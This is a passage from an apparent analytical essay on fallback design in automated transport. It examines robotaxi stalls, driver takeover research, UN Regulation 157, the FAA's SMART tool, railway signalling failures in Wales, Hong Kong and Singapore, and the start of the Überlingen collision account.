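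Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble in the first hours in a filing to the state regulator. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. The count of stops includes those for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it overstates the number of cars stranded by dark signals.

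A small staff shortage can create a long queue. Suppose ten people are available and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its own. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need the same help at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

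Each car had reached a stable state, but whether a stop is harmless depends partly on how many other vehicles have also stopped. One car waiting at a junction is mostly a nuisance, but hundreds can block a city. A commentary by Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative conceded a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing emergency vehicles. According to KQED, one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

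Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The company's product director told a city hearing that cars at dark lights in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. If glare hid a working red light in a marked region, a car might be more likely to conclude that the light was dark and go through after stopping.

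### Choosing among safe states

Defenders of the minimal risk condition reply that neither case counts against stopping itself. They can say that both call for a better choice among the available states. Smith had already suggested ranking stopping places, from a live lane to a wide shoulder or a car park. An ordered list of fallbacks, like the one Zhong and colleagues gave their robot, is a start, but the right order changes with the situation, and each option depends on different knowledge.

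| Option | What must still work | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the current path | Brakes | Whether traffic behind can stop, and whether this is a tolerable place to stand |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering and sensors | Whether the way is clear and nobody is beside or under the car |
| Continue slowly | Most driving functions | How far the sensors can still see, and how fast other traffic is moving |
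| Wait for remote advice | Communications and available staff | How long an answer will take, and how many other cars are waiting |

After a collision, the choice between staying and pulling over depends on the risks of each. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, *D* the harm of dragging them, and *S* the expected harm of blocking the lane until somebody has checked. Pulling over is better only if *pD* < *S*. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only when *p* is below one in 1,000. On an unlit motorway, *S* is much larger, so moving is justified at a higher *p*. But the car has to estimate *p* using the same perception that may just have failed. The Cruise software would have needed a good estimate of *p* just when it had misclassified the collision.

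This weakens the original argument for stopping, that it needs little computation. A plain stop is simple but sometimes leaves the car in the wrong place, and choosing a better place brings back much of the complexity the fallback was meant to avoid. Designers can limit the damage by making the car stay still whenever it is unsure what it has hit. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. In the Cruise case, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

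The same advice seems to conflict with what happened in San Francisco two years later, when cars waited too long for people to answer. But serious collisions are rare and mostly happen one at a time, so a small team can respond to each quickly, whereas hundreds of traffic signals can go dark at once. An earthquake could produce both kinds of request together, and Waymo's surge alert would then notify the company of the queue but would not answer the requests. A time limit on waiting would get the cars moving again, but they would be treating the lack of an answer as permission to proceed, which is what a track circuit is designed to prevent.

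## The case for handing control to a person

Some Waymo cars requested human help when their software was uncertain about a dark junction. Zhong and colleagues also made a call for human help the last item on their robot's fallback list. Designers put people at the end of such lists because people can handle situations that no rule covers.

US Airways Flight 1549 is a famous example. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet. The checklist for a double engine failure was meant for aircraft above 20,000 feet, and the crew had no time to finish it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, earlier than the checklist called for. He then landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.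 The NTSB's accident report (2010) found that starting the generator early had kept the flight computers' stall protection available. Conventional software therefore limited the damage a mistake could do while Sullenberger improvised.

People can also use information that the system lacks. A driver can understand a police officer's gestures, and an air traffic controller can phone a colleague to ask what is going on. In the Cruise collision, a bystander could have seen at a glance that someone was under the car.

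The third argument is that a person can be held legally responsible. This is weaker, because responsibility doesn't give anyone more time to react. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded an alert only in the last 0.2 seconds. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

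### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known objection to human fallback comes from "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants whose operators had become supervisors of automatic control. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both tasks.

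Monitoring is hard because people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Manual skill also fades without use, which makes it hard to take over. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may be out of practice, yet taking over demands more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Whether relying on AI causes the same loss of skill is a separate empirical question.

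Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has not had that preparation.

She recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well. Her final irony is that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

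This limits the case for human fallback but does not refute it. Sullenberger had nearly 20,000 hours of flying experience. People can handle unforeseen problems when they have practised the routine work, but automation takes that practice away. The argument also applies to learned models, because it depends on how operators spend their day and hardly at all on how the automation works.

### The steps of a takeover

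A takeover consists of five steps, and a person can fail at any of them.

| Step | What a driver has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Register that the car needs a driver | The warning is late, or the driver is asleep |
| Understand | Work out what the car has stopped doing and what is on the road | The driver thinks the car is still steering |
| Decide | Choose between braking, steering and carrying on | The driver brakes when the lane beside is free |
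| Act | Use the controls | The driver has a phone in one hand |
| Stabilise | Get back to steady driving | The driver steers too far and swerves |

If the steps follow one another, the takeover succeeds only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(stabilise) < *T*,

where *T* is the time before harm becomes unavoidable. In practice they overlap. Drivers often grab the wheel before they know what is wrong, so a quick reaction doesn't show that they have understood the situation.

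The early steps take time even for experts. After the Hudson landing, investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who immediately turned back reached a runway at LaGuardia. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the bird strike and deciding what to do, the aircraft didn't reach the runway.

The standard summary of driver takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, which covers 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a warning they could hear or feel, and if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. This last result should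 worry designers, because a driver on the road might go months between takeovers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the spread rose together. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to make some drivers very slow, and a safety rule has to allow for them.

Takeover time in these studies usually ends when the driver first brakes or steers, so it leaves out the time drivers need to regain steady control. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A quicker reaction can also be a poorer one. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the situation worse.

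Later work has focused more on the quality of takeovers. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments on conditionally automated driving (SAE level 3). Takeovers were worse when drivers had been doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking. There was weak evidence that shorter warnings also made them worse. The displays that researchers had tested to help drivers during the takeover made no measurable difference. It may therefore be hard to speed up the understanding step with a better display, although a different design might still succeed. Most research on takeovers uses simulators, where participants know they are being tested and can't be hurt, so the measured times are probably shorter than tired drivers would need on familiar roads.

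### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand.

| Time from the demand | What the car does |
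|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and keeps driving, slowing down if necessary |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, including a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | If nobody has taken over, starts a minimum risk manoeuvre: turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stands still with the hazard lights on |

For an event the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the takeover demand early enough to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car travels 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². If it doesn't slow down during those ten seconds, it has to issue the demand at least 524 m before the motorway ends. Ten seconds is far too long for a sudden danger, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

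The regulation thus makes a person the first fallback and a stop the second. This is a better design than relying on the driver alone, as in the Ford crashes, but it has the problems of stopping, since the car may come to rest in a live lane. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, so the driver gets the full ten seconds only if enough of the car still works.

The car must wait ten seconds for somebody to take over, which is well above the 2.7-second average, but that limit doesn't measure how long the person needs to drive well. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds normally switches the system off by doing so, and then has to understand the situation and stabilise the car without its help.

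The car also has to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, issues a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning. These checks can catch a sleeping driver but may miss one who is absorbed in a film, because that driver still blinks and moves their head.

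### The FAA's scheduling and routing tool

Air traffic planning gives people much more time. On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI tool for spotting congestion and bad weather before they delay flights. It began at three airports around Washington. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams so that staff can consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead.

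*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes how specialists at a site near Washington work with the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers around the country. The specialists must first validate the system's advice, and local controllers can accept or decline it, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). SMART does not control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping them apart.

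The FAA extended the tool to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, after seven weeks. By the agency's own count, the early trial had helped to reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes on each. Three days after the expansion, a communications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. Officials and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, said that SMART had nothing to do with it, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

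House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. In their letter, which Ortutay and Funk quote, they warned that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", and said that frontline staff had received limited training. The controllers' union told NPR for *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool.

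Others are less worried. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that fears of the tool going rogue were overblown because people would still keep the planes apart. Representative Don Beyer, who had been sceptical, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his concerns, as Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

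There appears to be no published procedure for working without SMART. The tool's June fact sheet, FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems but does not mention outages. Neither does the contract announcement, FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The FAA may well have internal procedures, but outsiders can't judge them.

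### Why authority is not readiness

If SMART failed tomorrow, controllers would probably cope. They did the same work without it until this autumn, and because it plans hours ahead, they would have more time to take over than a driver has in a car. But these advantages may not last.

One reason to hand control to a person is that the older tools may disappear. SMART is part of a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the command centre's core system. The Department of Transportation says this platform replaces a decades-old system. Once the old system is gone, staff can't return to it, and a fault in the shared platform could disable other functions as well as the AI's advice.

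SMART may also change the traffic that people would have to take over. The FAA currently closes off large rectangular areas around storms, whereas SMART is supposed to find usable gaps between storms. If it fails while a line of flights is heading for one of these gaps, staff have to find out which flights depend on the gap and whether it is still open, and reroute them if it isn't. Under the current method, those flights would have gone around the storm from the start.

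Finally, today's staff learned the job without SMART. Bainbridge noticed that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. A good record of working through outages in 2027 would therefore be little evidence that staff could do the same in 2040.

Being able to reject a recommendation doesn't solve these problems. A controller who rejects one route still has the rest of the plan and the combined information behind it, but loses both when the whole tool fails. The FAA says that before SMART, controllers often had to gather such information from numerous screens and spreadsheets, so after noticing a failure, they would still have to put it together themselves.

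Staff also have to do that work fast enough, or a backlog will build up, as it did for Waymo's remote operators. In a hypothetical case where a busy afternoon requires 30 route changes an hour and each takes six minutes to work out by hand, two people will leave ten undone every hour, even if both have full authority and know what to do. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many of those it has already work mandatory overtime.

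The FAA could still restrict traffic until the workload is manageable. It paused flights in the Northeast on the day SMART launched, after a circuit failed at its Philadelphia facility and it found that a construction crew had cut the backup line. That outage had nothing to do with AI, but it showed that a planned backup may not work when it is needed. To show that people can take over from SMART, the FAA would have to switch it off in a realistic exercise at peak traffic and publish how long staff took to produce a workable plan.

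## Does the fallback keep the protections of normal operation? Evidence from railways

A backup can start when it should and still be less safe than the system it replaces if it starts without some of the data that kept people safe. This happened on three railways between 2017 and 2019. In each case, conventional software that didn't use machine learning lost a safety function, and staff kept running trains as if it still worked.

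### What each ETCS mode protects

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a good starting point because its designers wrote down what each mode does. Signalling computers send every train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a particular stretch of track. Onboard equipment brakes the train if the driver goes too fast or too far. The European Railway Agency's *Full supervision mode* (2023) describes the normal mode, Full Supervision, as providing "full protection against overspeed and overrun". The agency's *Partial supervision modes* (2023) lists seven other modes, including On Sight and Staff Responsible, for trains that lack the track data for full supervision.

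| Mode | What the equipment enforces | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full Supervision | Speed limits and the end of the movement authority | Drive within the displayed limits |
| On Sight | A speed limit for driving on sight, and the end of the authority | Make sure the track is clear, and obey any lower limits that the display doesn't show |
| Staff Responsible | A maximum speed, a maximum distance and the direction of travel | Check that the track is clear and the points are in the right position, and obey signs and signals beside the line |

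In On Sight mode, another train may be standing on the same track, so the driver must always be able to stop within the distance they can see. A symbol on the display shows the mode, and the driver has to acknowledge it. The European Railway Agency's *On Sight (OS)*, a chapter of its driver's handbook, explains that if the driver doesn't acknowledge the change within five seconds, the brakes come on until they do. At 40 km/h, a train covers about 56 m in five seconds.

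Staff Responsible mode has more requirements. On a line without trackside signals, the signaller must first give the driver a formal instruction, according to the European Railway Agency's *Staff responsible (SR)*. The driver then holds down a button for two seconds to acknowledge the mode. If the train travels farther than allowed, the equipment stops it.

These rules make it hard for a driver to enter a weaker mode without noticing. However, a driver can press the button without knowing which protections have gone, and some of the remaining protections depend on the driver. In Staff Responsible mode, for example, the driver of a stationary train can change the maximum speed and distance, and the new speed limit overrides the national one.

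ETCS can also supervise an automatic driving system. The European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* describes automatic train operation as a set of non-safety functions, because ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits. A railway could use ETCS in the same way to monitor a learned driving system, as in a Simplex design. If the learned system stopped driving, the protections would remain. But they depend on ETCS having the right limits. In October 2017, a railway in Wales ran trains for a morning without the right limits in place.

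### The Cambrian Coast restart

The Cambrian Coast line has used ETCS since 2011. It has no trackside signs for temporary speed restrictions, so drivers rely on the display in the cab. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs a failure on the line.

Just after 11 pm on 19 October, equipment on a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already released. The Radio Block Centre, the computer that issues these authorities, restarted because of the conflict. Its designers intended the restart as a safe response, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year. During the restart, the three trains in the area received no authority to move. Signallers resumed normal working at about 11:19 pm.

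The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions because, unlike permanent speed limits, they were kept in Radio Block Centre memory that does not survive a restart. A separate system called GEST stored a copy and should have sent it back automatically, but it failed to do so that night, probably because its database had become corrupted.

Before letting trains run again, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list. All seven appeared with green flags, indicating that the Radio Block Centre had them. GEST also had an internal check that should have kept the signallers' unlock button inactive if anything was missing, but the button worked as usual. The signallers followed the procedure correctly and put the line back into service.

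Trains started running at 7:17 the next morning. No one reported a problem with the first three to cross the affected section. At about 10:02 am, the fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at roughly 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the display.

Nobody was hurt, but the speed restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning of a train. A person who gets 20 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h would get only 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h. All seven lost restrictions protected people at level crossings.

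A technician then discovered that no train was receiving the restrictions. Signallers and drivers switched to spoken and written instructions while engineers tried further restarts, none of which worked. Finally, the engineers deleted the database and re-entered the restrictions by hand. They sent out a slow test train, whose driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 3:50 pm. The repair destroyed the logs that could have shown whether the database was corrupt.

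### A display that shared the fault

GEST's software consisted of several small programs called threads. One thread sent the restrictions to the Radio Block Centre and updated the signallers' screen with the restrictions it held. When that thread failed, both tasks stopped, so the screen kept showing the restrictions that had been in force before the restart.

This is a single point of failure, and it made the signallers' check worthless when they needed it. The chance of an undetected loss is

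*P*(undetected loss) = *P*(upload fails) × *P*(check misses it, given that the upload has failed).

Suppose the upload fails once in 1,000 restarts and signallers overlook one in 100 wrong displays. With 11 restarts a year and a display that works independently, an undetected loss would happen about once in 9,000 years. If the same fault always freezes the display, signallers would miss every loss, and an undetected loss would happen about once in 90 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a shared fault can make a check much less effective even when the procedure stays the same.

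Railway standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. The speed restrictions needed level 4, but GEST reached only level 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' comparison to make up the difference. RAIB found that the design documents never stated that information for the screen had to take a different route from the upload. The programmers in Spain were probably unaware that the separate route mattered.

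The fault left clues that nobody had a reason to look for. Normally the flags disappear after a restart and return one at a time as the system confirms each restriction. With this fault, they all came back at once, already green. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room that was normally empty, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual covered it.

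Drivers were the remaining safeguard. British rules require them to read weekly notices of speed restrictions and report any that the display omits. It isn't clear whether the first three drivers noticed the omission. The fourth did, but only after passing through the restriction. RAIB warns that staff who rely heavily on the display may trust it over what they remember from the notices.

Ansaldo STS was developing GEST for a French high-speed line at the same time, and engineers in France had already removed the weakness while solving a different problem. Track maintenance staff managed the restrictions on that line, and they worked in a different place from the signallers. They would have had to check the screen after every restart, so the engineers moved the restrictions into permanent memory to spare them the inconvenience. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales but considered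 it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers had a screen to check.

### Hot and warm standby in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, had a different problem because its backup computer was designed to start with incomplete data. In 2015 MTR ordered new signalling for seven lines from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. The system on the Tsuen Wan Line had three computers for each control area.

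- Computer A was in charge.
- Computer B was a hot standby. It held the same data as A at all times, so that it could take over immediately.
- Computer C was a warm standby. It was running, but held only part of the data and had to rebuild the rest when it took over.

A hot standby can copy a fault along with the data, so corrupted data that makes A fail may make B fail as well. The engineers therefore withheld some data from C, which was in another station with its own power supply. This reduced the chance of all three failing together, but it gave C more work to do just as it became responsible for the trains.

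*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's safety regulator, EMSD, states that A or B sent C an update every 100 milliseconds but left out six kinds of data, including the conflict zones. A conflict zone is a place that only one train may enter at a time, such as a crossover, where trains move from one track to another. C should have rebuilt the missing data by combining live information from the trackside equipment with details stored in its own database. A programming error prevented this, so C had no conflict zone at the crossover outside Central station.

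The error came from an attempt to make the system safer. In June 2017, the contractor discovered that its software was copying everything to C, contrary to the design, and it introduced the fault while correcting this the following month. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019) reports that the investigation panel set up by MTR identified three errors by the contractor: its documents did not state that it had excluded the conflict zone data from the transfer, its program failed to recreate that data, and nothing prevented C from taking over without it.

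### Ten minutes under the third computer

On 18 March 2019, MTR held a drill to practise losing both A and B, with 34 empty trains imitating the rush hour. At about 2:34 am, staff switched off the two computers and C took over. All the trains stopped and C cancelled their routes, as designed. Controllers then restarted the trains one at a time.

At 2:41:32, a controller sent a departure command to a train at Central, and C set the train's route across the crossover. At 2:43:53, the controller lifted a restriction on the order in which trains could use the platforms, a routine step that allowed a waiting train to come in. Eight seconds later, C gave that train a route across the same crossover. Both trains set off automatically. The driver of the incoming train saw the other one and pressed the emergency stop, but his train was still moving at 19 km/h when it hit the other, which was travelling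 at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

The initial stop had worked as well as a track circuit turning a signal red. As in Wales, the danger came when trains started again. If the fallback is to stop, a person or system therefore has to confirm that the protections are back before the stop ends.

C was also there mainly for convenience. Felix Schmid of the University of Birmingham, one of EMSD's experts, noted that MTR had asked for the extra computer to meet a strict availability target. The regulator's consultants found that nobody had demonstrated the need for C or its benefits. If A and B had failed without it, the trains could have waited, though the delay would have been long.

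Designers of a fallback for an AI-augmented system face the same choice about what to copy. Suppose a car's learned perception model has tracked a pedestrian who is now hidden behind a van. A simple fallback controller that copies the model's list of objects may also copy the errors that made the model fail, but one that starts with an empty list will have no record of the pedestrian.

### The bubble at Joo Koon

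On 15 November 2017, a metro train in Singapore ran into another at Joo Koon station and injured 37 people. The operator, SMRT, was running a new signalling system on an extension of the East-West Line and an old one on the rest. The new system, made by Thales, tracks trains by radio and keeps other trains out of a zone around each one, which officials called a protective bubble.

The train in front lost its original bubble when its radio signalling equipment developed a fault. As a fallback, the system treated the train as an obstruction that could not communicate and put a replacement bubble around it. This worked at first. Later the train passed a set of points with an electrical circuit that engineers had not yet adapted to the new signalling. This removed the replacement bubble too, the motoring site Torque reported. According to the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru, the old signalling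 continued to protect the train, which may explain why it had no trouble on the older part of the line.

Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* gives the first findings of Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA). Because of a signalling anomaly, a six-car train stopped at Joo Koon at about 8:18 am to let passengers off. The stopped train no longer had its protection, so the train behind detected it as a three-car train, calculated too large a gap and ran into it.

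Staff knew something was wrong with the signalling, but they thought the train still had a bubble. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) explains that neither the controllers nor the drivers knew the system could remove it. Thales had not anticipated this either, because several failures had to occur in a particular order, so nobody could have written a procedure or trained staff for it. The control centre let the second train continue in automatic mode.

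The second train's driver could have switched to a restricted manual mode or pressed the emergency stop if they had known. According to the train's logs, the driver could not brake in time. Like air traffic controllers who can reject an AI tool's advice, the driver had the authority to intervene but could make little use of it without the necessary information.

### Comparing the three losses

| | Cambrian Coast | Hong Kong | Joo Koon |
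|---|---|---|---|
| Protection lost | Seven temporary speed restrictions | The rule that only one train may enter a crossover | The zone that kept other trains away |
| What staff saw | Green flags for all seven restrictions | A switchover that went as planned | A signalling anomaly, but no reason to think the bubble had gone |
| Who could have noticed | Drivers who remembered the restrictions | Almost nobody before the trains moved | Controllers, if they had known that the bubble could disappear |
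| Time between loss and danger | About eight hours until the first morning train | About ten minutes | The rest of the journey to Joo Koon |
| Main changes | Restrictions moved to permanent memory | Corrections to the software, more simulation and wider independent assessment | Corrections to the software and the track circuit, and separation of the two signalling systems |

The Hong Kong and Joo Koon collisions both happened because a computer lacked information about where a train could safely go and let trains move anyway. After the Hong Kong collision, LTA said that preliminary information pointed to completely different causes from those at Joo Koon, which is right as far as the faulty code is concerned.

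Whether a warning would have helped depends partly on the time between losing protection and being in danger. Drivers who have to take over an automated car may have only seconds, but here the staff had minutes or hours. In *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, the opposition politician Gerald Giam pointed out that both of the Joo Koon train's bubbles had disappeared long before the collision. An alert when the replacement bubble vanished would have allowed the control centre to keep the following train in manual mode or hold it back.

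Most of the permanent changes were meant to prevent the loss from happening again and left the operators' displays as they were. Singapore separated the two signalling systems until the whole line could move to the new one, which forced some passengers to change to a bus and back. In Hong Kong, MTR suspended train tests and extended its independent assessor's work to cover them. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported that the new system would start in 2025 at the earliest.

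The Welsh control centre first added a human check. After every restart, staff had to enter the restrictions by hand and send out a test train. A later procedure replaced this with a second restart, during which staff confirmed the upload using a data logger outside GEST. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. These checks were better than the original one because they didn't depend on the GEST screen. Since May 2022, a long-term repair has kept the restrictions in the Radio Block Centre's own permanent memory.

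### Would better verification have been enough?

Testing would probably have caught at least the Hong Kong fault. When EMSD ran the same software in simulators after the collision, it again let two trains into the crossover together. Nobody had run that test beforehand. It was a fairly obvious test, since C existed only to take over from A and B, and keeping trains apart at crossovers is a basic function of signalling. But the contractor's documents didn't mention that C had to recreate the conflict zones, so nobody designed a test for it.

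A careful review could also have found the Welsh fault. The project's hazard log required the GEST screen to match the data in the Radio Block Centre, but the test meant to confirm this didn't check what would happen if the software failed. RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a separate product would probably have exposed the problem. The independent assessor asked for evidence that somebody had assessed GEST, then closed the question after receiving a French review of a version that was still changing.

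It is less clear that verification would have found the Joo Koon fault. The failure required both a defect on a train and an unmodified circuit on the track, while two signalling systems temporarily shared a line. A simulator can reproduce this combination only once engineers have thought of it.

Verification also failed to catch the software error in Hong Kong. MTR's independent safety assessor questioned the quality of the software from October 2018, and by February 2019 considered the likelihood of unsafe failures unacceptably high. The contractor had finished most of its extra checks by 1 March without finding the error. An independent software audit was running late. EMSD, the regulator, thought the audit might have found the error, but its own consultants thought it might not have. Another of EMSD's experts, Roderick Smith of Imperial College London, said that testing complex software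 for every possible event is difficult and perhaps impossible.

The British regulator accepts this limit even for the repaired Welsh system. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, explains that testing could not guarantee the software completely, so the case for it rests mainly on compliance with development standards. Earlier editions of the same standards applied to the original system, although its developers departed from the usual process. Compliance is good evidence of careful work, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone to show that a protection is present at a given time.

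Simon French, then RAIB's chief inspector, argued that digital railways "need to detect when they have failed" and report it to the people who need to know. The Welsh and Singaporean cases support his argument. In both, an independent indication of the failure would have given staff time to take simple actions they already knew, such as issuing written instructions or driving manually.

The Hong Kong case supports a stricter version of the idea. EMSD's consultants concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers and drivers to do more. An alarm when C set the conflicting route would have come too late. The best time to act was ten minutes earlier, when C took over without conflict zones. A check then could have found that they were missing and kept the trains standing. The trains had already stopped, so the check would have caused a delay but no new danger.

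Better verification would probably have prevented the Hong Kong and Welsh incidents, but verification alone was not enough, because nobody could tell beforehand which errors it had missed. An independent indication doesn't replace verification either. The Welsh signallers' screen was meant to be independent, and it failed because nobody had verified that it was. Where possible, the system should block a restart without its protections, so that nobody has to notice they are missing. Where it can't reliably check for them, operators need information that reaches them by a separate route, like the test train's display.

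This is harder to apply to AI. The Welsh signallers had a printed list of seven restrictions, so a working display would have shown them exactly what was missing. A learned model that warns of hazards has no such list, and a screen without warnings may mean that there are no hazards to report or that the model has stopped contributing. Engineers can confirm that the model is running and receiving valid data, but operators still won't know which hazards it would have found.

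## Do operators know what has been lost? Evidence from air traffic control

On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich apparently didn't know that technicians had disconnected his screen's visual conflict alert, which warned of possible collisions. Two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Unlike the Welsh signallers' screen, which had shown false information, the Zurich screen only lacked a warning, so it looked the same as it would have with no conflict.

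One aircraft was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo flight with two pilots. Zurich controlled that part of German airspace under an agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the night in enough detail to show what the controller did and did not know.

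### Normal and fallback radar

Zurich's main radar computer combined the signals from several radar stations and matched each aircraft to its flight plan, so that the right label appeared beside it automatically. It also looked for conflicts and gave two alerts:

- The visual alert appeared on the screen two minutes before aircraft at similar heights were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other.
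- The audible alert, the words "conflict, conflict", played once when they were already that close.

A separate fallback computer received the same radar data but had no link to the flight plans. In fallback mode, controllers could still see every aircraft, but they had to label new ones by hand and had no visual alert. The rules required them to keep aircraft at least 7 miles apart instead of 5.

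That night, technicians were changing how Zurich divided up its upper airspace. To do this, they disconnected the main computer from the controllers' screens. The computer kept running, and the audible alert still worked because it had its own line to a loudspeaker. If the computer itself had failed, the audible alert would have been lost too. A controller who knew only that the radar was in fallback mode therefore couldn't tell which alerts were left.

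The audible alert was a poor substitute for the visual one. If two aircraft are *d* miles apart and closing at speed *v*, they meet after *d/v*. The Boeing and the Tupolev were closing at about 710 knots, so the audible alert could give only

6.5/710 hours ≈ 33 seconds

of warning. The visual alert would have given two minutes more. The radar picture was refreshed only every 12 seconds, so a controller who reacted to the audible alert might have seen two or three updates before the collision.

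### The last 25 minutes

The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 | Controllers' screens switch to fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest |
| After 21:23 | Direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres are off |
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing levels off at 36,000 feet, as cleared |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev calls Zurich, also at 36,000 feet and about 64 miles from the Boeing |
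| About 21:33 | The visual alert would have appeared |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
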